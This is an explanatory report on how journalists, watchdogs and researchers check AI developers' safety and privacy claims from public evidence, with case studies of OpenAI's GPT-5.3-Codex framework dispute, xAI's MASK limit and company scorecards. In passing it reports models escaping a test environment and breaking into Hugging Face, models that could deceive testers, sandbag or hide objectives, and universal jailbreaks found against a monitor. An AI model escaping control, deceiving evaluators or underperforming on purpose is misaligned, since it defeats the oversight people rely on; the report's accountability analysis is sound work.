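# Checking AI developers' safety and privacy claims with public evidence

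## What AI developers claim and what outsiders can see

AI developers publish many claims about safety and privacy, such as that they tested a model before release, that safeguards stop it from helping with dangerous requests, and that they store, share or delete users' conversations only in certain ways. Journalists, campaign groups and academic researchers try to verify these claims. Most of them work from public evidence, which means anything an outsider can lawfully obtain without the developer's special permission, including published documents, a product's behaviour, network traffic on one's own device and open court files. Inside access, which requires the developer's permission or a legal order, covers material such as internal records, staff interviews, server logs and unreleased models.

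How much outsiders can check with public evidence depends on the claim. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, OpenAI claimed that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.) If that were false, an outsider with access to both models could send each the same few hundred jailbreaks and find that they work about as often on Astra as on Sol. The result would be open to dispute because the outsider's prompts would differ from OpenAI's, but it would still be evidence against the claim.

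A privacy claim from the same company is much harder to check. ChatGPT has a "temporary chat" mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. OpenAI states on its help page, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, that it does not use such a chat to improve its models while the chat remains temporary, and that it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If OpenAI did train on these chats, the user's screen would look the same. A later model might repeat an odd phrase from one of them, but models repeat very little of their training text word for word, so years without a repeat would be weak evidence that OpenAI had not trained on the chats. If OpenAI kept the copies for 60 days, an outsider would ordinarily see no sign of it, because the evidence would be on OpenAI's servers.

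### Four kinds of claim

The jailbreak claim and the temporary-chat claim differ in where the evidence would be if they were false. Claims in general can be sorted the same way into four kinds.

| What the claim is about | Example | What an outsider could see if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a document | A developer announces that a new version of its safety policy only clarifies the old one | The two versions, side by side |
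| The behaviour of a product | OpenAI: Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18 | The replies that test accounts receive |
| Where data goes once it leaves the user | A privacy policy lists the companies that receive chat data | Traffic from the user's own device, as far as the first server that receives it |
| What happened inside the company | OpenAI: an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, can block its internal use | Usually nothing, unless a leak, a lawsuit or an accident brings it out |

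Outsiders can check only part of what developers claim about data. A user can record what a browser or app sends and to whom, but not what the developer later passes on from its own servers. A true statement about data can also leave a false impression. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a network study of 20 chatbots, found that the extra notices shown when users open a private chat mainly cover retention, training and personalisation, not tracking. The developer could keep every promise in such a notice while an analytics company still learned of the visit.

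Many claims belong to more than one kind. "We delete your chats" is a claim about the product, since the chat should no longer appear, and about the company's conduct, since the company has to erase the stored copy. OpenAI's overview of Astra puts refusals of dangerous requests and limits for teenagers in the same numbered list as the monitoring of models inside the company, but confirming the refusals provides no evidence about the monitoring.

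### Where developers make their claims

Developers make their longest safety claims in system cards, the reports they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), distinguished these from model cards, which cover a single model, and complained that the contents varied too much for comparison. Meta broke down the training data by source in its card for LLaMA, but mentioned only a "new mix" of data in the card for LLaMA 2. Readers cannot easily tell whether a company is hiding information or doesn't have it. Developers also change system cards after publication. OpenAI (2026) logged a change to the alignment evaluations in its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September and a new appendix a week later, so anyone who wants to hold a company to its card needs a dated copy.

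Safety frameworks are policies that set out which model capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards each level requires. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one, under names such as Preparedness Framework or Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and external review. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office each update to their frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within thirty days. Neither rule requires developers to list what changed. Zhu estimates that developers' own accounts of their revisions do not fully identify 64% of material changes.

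Privacy claims are more scattered. To cover six chatbot developers, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) had to draw on 28 documents: privacy policies, sub-policies, and the FAQs and guidance linked from chat windows. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the interface of Amazon's Nova chatbot. Terms of service, the contract a user accepts, add rules on what the company may do with inputs and what the user may do with the product.

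Help pages often contain the most exact promises, along with their exceptions. Outsiders need these details to check a claim such as "we delete your data," because they must first know which data it covers. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to schedule a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the chat's link to the account or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) lists exceptions at other companies, including up to seven years for chats that Anthropic has flagged on safety grounds and three years for chats that Google's human reviewers have read.

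Executives also make claims in interviews and posts, some of which nobody can check. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's S-1, the form that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells stock, is more useful because a company can be liable to investors for material misstatements in it. Anthropic acknowledged there that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Such admissions deserve some extra trust because they don't make the company look better to buyers. They are still not neutral, because lawyers write risk factors to protect the company from later lawsuits, which pushes them towards describing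 the worst case.

California's SB 53, which also governs safety frameworks, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly notes an exemption for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Showing a breach may therefore require evidence of what the company knew, which is held inside the company.

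### Who does the checking

Reporters and academics do much of this work, together with nonprofit groups such as the Midas Project, whose AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. There is a case for this work even if AI companies are no more dishonest than other companies. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) expect AI developers reporting on their own products to face incentives similar to those of the tobacco industry, which for about fifty years concealed data on the harm its products did.

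A few outside organisations get more access than the public. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release, and developers have fixed problems they found. But developers decide who gets this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Official status does not guarantee much access either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in 2025 for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the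 testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

Developers have some good reasons to restrict outside access. Server logs contain other people's conversations, and a full account of a biological-weapons test could help somebody build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. They also expect public evidence to reveal less over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, and may publish less for fear of helping attackers. Systems will also become more complex, so their final answers will tell observers less about how they reached them. They will also be more capable of deceiving testers or underperforming on purpose.

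Even ordinary AI products are hard for outsiders to test systematically. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on chatbots that give health information, lists terms of service that forbid automated use, limits on the number of requests, and software that detects and blocks bots. Researchers who test despite these barriers risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. Researchers can often use the API instead, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, but it may lack the consumer app's memory, cookies and extra safety layers, so a good result there may not hold for the app. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that terms typically become stricter over time and proposes a standard addendum that expressly permits genuine research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessment of whether developers comply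 with their safety frameworks as limited so far, partly because no standard external audit exists.

### From a claim to a test

Every method of checking a claim from outside follows the same steps. The checker states the claim exactly, works out something observable that would differ if the claim were false, looks for that difference, and draws an inference about the claim.

Working out exactly what a developer has claimed takes more care than it seems to. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested and whether the two match, which they often don't. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as that the model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts on some benchmark, from normative ones,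 such as that the model is safe enough to release. An outsider could in principle rerun the benchmark with the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, but developers tend to withhold some of these. Measurements can't settle whether a model is safe enough until somebody defines what would count as unsafe.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) illustrates the whole process. It tests the claim that users can delete a chatbot's long-term memory, the information about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. The study covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. If deletion works, a chatbot should be unable to produce a detail that it could only have learned from the deleted material. The researchers invented two people with unusual personal details, so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess, and disclosed the details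 in ordinary conversation. Then they deleted everything and asked the chatbots about the details. Deletion greatly reduced the leakage, but all five products still revealed some details, including some about health and self-harm.

The test shows only that the controls left some information within the chatbots' reach in June and July 2026, when the researchers collected their data. It could not show where that information was stored or why it remained. The researchers also used a language model to judge the replies, so a few of the hits may be mistakes. Whether a hit contradicts a developer's promise depends on the promise's exact wording. A detail that resurfaces the day after deletion contradicts a promise that the chatbot forgets at once, but not OpenAI's promise to schedule a deleted chat for erasure within 30 days.

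One genuine counterexample refutes a claim of the form "we never do X", but no number of clean tests can prove it, because the next test might reveal a violation. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this reasoning to models themselves in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Testing a model's outputs can show that it has a capability, because it performs the task, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

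A single failure does not refute the claim that "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", which allows for a 6% failure rate. Forty failures in 200 comparable prompts would refute it, because a 6% failure rate would produce about twelve. One authentic test record confirms the claim that "we tested the model before release", but failing to find a record does not refute it, because the company may not have published one.

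### How much a clean result is worth

Tests that find no violations cannot prove a claim that something never happens, but they can be evidence for it, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a claim is true and runs a test that never flags a true claim. The test finds no violation. How confident should the observer be now?

Picture 100 claims like this one, of which 80 are true and 20 false. If the test catches a false claim 30% of the time, it exposes 6 of the 20. The other 14 pass, along with all 80 true ones. So 80 of the 94 claims that pass are true, about 85%, and the observer has learned little. If the test catches false claims 95% of the time, it exposes 19, only one false claim passes, and 80 out of 81 is about 99%. Writing *d* for the probability that the test detects a false claim (its power), the observer's new confidence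 is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *d*)).

Repeating a weak test helps if the repeats are independent. Five independent tests that each detect 30% of false claims would together miss only 17% of them, and five null results would raise confidence in a claim from 80% to about 96%. But independence is hard to achieve. If a test misses a false claim because the model recognises tests, or because the API lacks the feature at fault, a second run will probably miss it for the same reason, and a thousand clean runs may provide little more evidence than one.

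False alarms weaken accusations in a similar way. Suppose the test that catches 30% of false claims also flags 5% of true ones. Among the 100 claims, it would flag 6 of the 20 false ones and 4 of the 80 true ones, so four in ten accusations would be against companies that told the truth. This is why Jarin and colleagues used unusual details, because a chatbot that says someone "lives in London" may be guessing rather than remembering.

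One way to estimate *d* is to run the test where the answer is already known. Jarin and colleagues also questioned the chatbots with memory switched on, which shows how often their questions bring out details that are certainly available. If the chatbots had recalled nothing with memory on, their failure to recall details after deletion would not have been evidence that the details were gone. For claims about conduct inside a company, outsiders often can't run such a trial, and *d* is close to zero. For example, questioning GPT-6 Astra would give an outsider almost no evidence of whether OpenAI completed its alignment evaluation before staff began to use the model.

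## Comparing a developer's documents with its conduct

The easiest way to check a safety claim is to compare a developer's publications with one another. For example, an outsider can find a discrepancy without prompting the model if its system card reports that it has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework but gives no sign of the safeguard the framework requires at that threshold.

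### The procedure

The comparison starts with dated copies of the framework in force on release day and the card as it first appeared. Storing the same pages in the Internet Archive helps, because a company can dispute a critic's own screenshot.

The checker then rewrites the commitment as a conditional, such as "if the model reaches level X, safeguard Y must be in place first." Most frameworks can be rewritten this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in every policy it originally studied. The conditional should also state which use of the model the commitment covers and when the safeguard is due. For example, a rule about models that staff use internally does not cover a public release.

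The next step is to find evidence that the model reached X. The best evidence is a statement by the developer, such as one in its system card, because the company cannot easily contest what it published itself. Outsiders can rarely measure whether a model can automate cyberattacks, and the company could contest any measurement they made.

Evidence about Y is harder to find, because public documents usually just don't mention a missing safeguard. How much can be inferred from the omission depends on what the developer promised to disclose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing information about its safeguards for any model beyond its "High" threshold, though it may summarise or redact that information. After such a promise, if a model's card doesn't mention a required safeguard, that is fair evidence that the safeguard was absent.

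Finally, the checker asks the company for a reply and records the exact wording. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case in which the reply changed. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional ones.

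A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. That is plausible but unproven, since spending longer on each problem can also raise a model's scores considerably. Google's replies do establish that, by its own account, it made a safety decision using evaluations it had not disclosed to the public.

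### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches. High means that a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was this capable but could not rule it out.

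The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

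Under the commitment, if a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have High-standard safeguards against misalignment before deploying it internally on a large scale. The dispute is whether this requirement applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

| Passage | Wording | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | Midas Project: no mention of autonomy |
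| Framework: the risk described beside those safeguards | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could get round OpenAI's controls | OpenAI |
| Framework: entry on long-range autonomy | If the model is also High in a tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | OpenAI, though the column is headed "Potential response" |
| Framework: appendix on misaligned models | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one way to meet the standard | Neither: autonomy matters, but OpenAI must show that it is absent |
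| System card: introduction | The High rating means "activating the associated safeguards" | Midas Project |
| System card: note on internal deployment | The framework "could give the impression" that High capability alone is enough | OpenAI, though it wrote this after the fact |

The Midas Project's reading fits the list of safeguards better. OpenAI wrote conditions into that list, applying safeguards against misuse to external deployment and safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. If autonomy was a further condition, it should have been listed there too. Zvi Mowshowitz called the passage unambiguous in the newsletter post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

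OpenAI's reading has more support than these critics allow. The framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", so each one should address a risk in the same row of the table. The only risk in the cybersecurity row that involves a misaligned model begins "in conjunction with" autonomy. Ten months before the dispute, a critic of OpenAI with no stake in GPT-5.3-Codex had also found the text unclear. AI Lab Watch, a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks developers' safety practices, published *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It stated that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and complained in a footnote that the passages on autonomy made the rule confusing.

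Under both readings, OpenAI needed evidence that the model lacked autonomy, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the standard by showing this, and the framework suggests doing so with an evaluation of long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are unnecessary only if the model lacks autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks.

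The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz, but OpenAI did not explain what score would indicate long-range autonomy. OpenAI described "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated network attacks, and the US government's AI testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also linked its recent gains in hacking ability to models that work alone for longer. But the model failed 3 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks, including one that required it to evade detection, and the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Those failures are evidence that the model could not yet run a difficult campaign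 unaided.

OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy robustly. Mowshowitz argues that in both cases a developer should assume a dangerous capability it cannot rule out. That seems right, at least when OpenAI's own policy warns about the two capabilities together.

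The card also contains direct evidence about the safeguards, so the Midas Project did not have to rely on what the card left out. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its internal models for five months, and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the system reviewed activity only after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report sets out how harm could occur, what would prevent it and how well that works.

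The complaint, as Nolan reported it, is less exact in treating the release as the moment of breach, because the disputed clause concerns large-scale internal use. The framework does not define "large-scale", and OpenAI has not published when staff began using the model widely. Still, the card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as an internally deployed model. Judging by these documents, OpenAI lacked the safeguards required by the more natural reading of its policy and did not publish the evidence required by its own reading. This does not show that the model was misaligned.

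### What happened after the complaint

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws", and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The office of California's attorney general, which enforces SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to state the autonomy condition explicitly in future versions of the framework.

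It is also unclear which document the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's framework under the California law, and describes the Preparedness Framework as a statement of OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has looser wording on safeguards, saying that OpenAI will take "appropriate" measures to bring risks down to "acceptable levels". It is undated. If it was already in force in February, a breach of the Preparedness Framework would not automatically have breached the framework that the law makes binding.

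The question came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models reportedly worked alone for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the misalignment safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt. These were newer models, so the incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but OpenAI will find it much harder to use the same defence again.

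Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the level above High, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer, but promised a technical report after a review. Without a statement from OpenAI that the models had reached Critical, the critics had to argue from the definition. Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it, but noted that one test requires previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have shown. The framework's alternative test does not mention severity, and requires a model to carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The remaining argument would be over whether the strategy was novel and Hugging Face was "hardened", and the framework defines neither word.

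In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in. By then the company was also asking California for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its critics a much simpler case. In August 2025 it published a safety policy with a numerical limit: by Gallagher's account, it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models will assert things that they believe to be false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a MASK score of 71.9%.

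AI Lab Watch spotted the discrepancy. The Information then reported, citing company documents, that xAI had violated its policy. It quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

On this evidence, xAI broke its rule. OpenAI could point to words in its framework that supported its reading, but the limit Gallagher describes has no exception for coding models, and xAI could have included one when it published the policy a week earlier. The case for an exception is also weak. A coding model may seldom face the kinds of questions in MASK, but users give it control of their files and rely on its reports of what it has done, so dishonesty could do more harm there than in a chat.

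xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the figure is below the limit only if it is a rate of lying, a small slip which shows that a watchdog's articles need checking too. A score one point under a limit may reflect real improvement or training aimed at the test, and the number alone cannot tell an outsider which.

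### Changes to the text

Comparing a developer's conduct with its policy reveals no breach if the developer changes the policy first. Developers sometimes do this openly. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that Anthropic had also published a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's law.

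Other changes go unannounced. Zhu estimates that developers' own accounts do not fully identify most material changes, which suggests that this is common. To find unannounced changes, a checker can list every promise in the old version and look for its counterpart in the new one. Software that compares documents line by line is less useful when a company has reorganised the whole text, as OpenAI did in April 2025, because it marks nearly everything as changed.

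AI Lab Watch found that the rewrite dropped two promises. The earlier framework, which OpenAI (2023) had introduced as a "living document", committed the company to testing versions of its models that were fine-tuned (trained further) for particular kinds of misuse. In its account of testing, the new version mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI might do before releasing a model's weights. The old version also promised audits by independent third parties, while the new one promises outside evaluation only where OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. Of the twelve entries in OpenAI's change log, the one on testing mentions "more detail" but not the dropped commitment, and none covers the audits. AI Lab Watch judged the new wording on audits weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

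OpenAI was free to put the note in the GPT-5.3-Codex card if the note only clarified the framework. If the note changed the framework, it should have gone through the framework's update process, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes. Anyone who read only the framework would not have known about the new condition.

Companies can also change how a product behaves without publishing anything about it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and tracked their refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They found evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced. Such monitoring can show that a model's behavior has changed, but not whether the company intended the change.

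### Whether test results support the rating

The procedure takes the developer's rating of its model as given. AI Lab Watch has challenged the ratings themselves. In 2025 it argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions that models lacked dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had matched or beaten human experts on several biology tests, and OpenAI still rated it below High without explaining what result would have changed its mind. AI Lab Watch also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. (Even then the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct although its tests did not establish it.)

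OpenAI's framework suggests that no single score can settle a rating, because the decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is a reasonable way to decide, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether a judgement was careful or merely convenient. AI Lab Watch asked only that companies explain how they interpret the results and what would change their minds.

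In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI names three skills that damaging cyberattacks have required, matches a benchmark to each, and explains that a model must pass all three before it can count as High. But the discussion gives no numerical pass marks. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench. It scored 87% on that benchmark and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, so if CVE-Bench alone decided the result, the pass mark was between those scores.

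Testing has also improved in some areas. OpenAI gave the model many attempts at each hacking challenge. It also counted refusals as successes when judging whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that a cautious model would not look incapable. But the model still got only one attempt at each problem in a test of real problems from OpenAI's own AI research. OpenAI also ruled out a High rating for AI self-improvement without stating what score would have earned one.

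The larger change is that OpenAI now often assumes a model has a dangerous capability when it cannot rule it out. It then no longer has to argue that the model is harmless in that area, and the question becomes whether its safeguards are good enough.

### How many claims are precise enough to check

Two studies from 2026 suggest that most claims in developers' disclosures are too vague or too thinly documented to compare with the developers' conduct. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with it. Chaudhury rated 21% of the claims directly verifiable under a six-field scoring scheme. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and missing access to the material needed to repeat it. GPT-5.3-Codex's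 autonomy rating has all three problems.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between about 13% and 33%. Claims from the same document also tend to share its faults, which makes the estimate less certain. Chaudhury devised the scoring scheme, and more claims would pass under a more lenient one.

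In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford, and rated each on a three-point scale aligned with OECD principles. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported. Among safety claims, only 26.3% were well supported, 28.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between.

The larger sample is less representative of the leading developers. Anyone can publish a model card on Hugging Face, so the sample may include small teams with little time for documentation, and HELM reports are written by outside evaluators rather than the models' developers. Mahule's margin of error, 33.5% to 42.8%, applies to all the claims together. It accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement over how to rate a claim, which matters when the middle category is so large.

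Averaging the percentages would be misleading, because they measure different things. A claim can count as well supported because it cites respectable evidence, yet give too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. Neither study measured how many claims were false. The 79% of claims that failed Chaudhury's test include some that are true, and some that an outsider could check by another method, such as querying the model.

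### When the documents match

Most of the safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex case drew no complaint. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misuse before OpenAI releases a model with High cybersecurity capability to the public. The card describes training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for some users, so a checker would record a match.

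The same card shows that a match between a developer's documents and its conduct is weak evidence that its safeguards work. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged. Outside testers recruited by OpenAI found six complete "universal" jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six harmful test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, partly because users who got past the safeguards would still face detection and bans. That may be correct, but the card only summarizes the argument, and the full version is in an internal Safeguards Report. Outsiders must trust OpenAI that the safeguards existed as described and that it kept them running after launch.

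A developer's conduct may also match its policy because the policy requires very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that even OpenAI's framework ultimately leaves every safeguard optional. The framework's text supports this argument, since the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its separate legal document, because Anthropic wrote it to be easy to satisfy.

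This gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz, who believes OpenAI broke its framework, points out that enforcing the rule punishes the company for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. If OpenAI had left misalignment out of its framework, or the shortcomings of its monitoring out of the card, the Midas Project would have had much less to compare.

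## Scoring companies from their published documents

Researchers build scorecards to compare companies, because a dispute over one commitment, such as OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards, reveals little about how a company compares with its competitors. They choose a list of questions, called indicators, and define what earns a point on each. They collect evidence up to a cut-off date, score the companies, give them a chance to respond, and combine the results using weights. A different choice at almost any of these steps can change which company ranks first.

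### Turning promises into points

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies.

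The commitments were too general to score as written. The seventh, for example, commits companies "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and wrote scoring criteria for each one. To earn the point on trust and safety teams, a company needed documents that identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Each indicator was worth one point or zero, so scoring sixteen companies took 480 decisions.

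The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, blog posts and model cards. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since each company then controls its own score. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs and recorded a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

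That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people awarding points at random at the rate in the final scores, about 53%, would agree about half the time. The two scorers also disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), one more than Anthropic (80%). Google had 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and no company outside it scored above 53%. Apple came last with four points (13%). The average score was 53%.

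Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking, or otherwise marking, AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
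| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest average, for watermarking, is partly an artefact of the scoring. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, so the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking. Each received four points, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%.

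Wang and colleagues report the lowest average score, for weight security, as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The two averages differ by three points out of 48 because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, zero for weight security in the text but all three available points in the table of scores. Outsiders can trace the discrepancy only because the researchers published every score.

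### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public documentation. Wang and colleagues warn that a company may have kept a promise without saying so, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They also accept that a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

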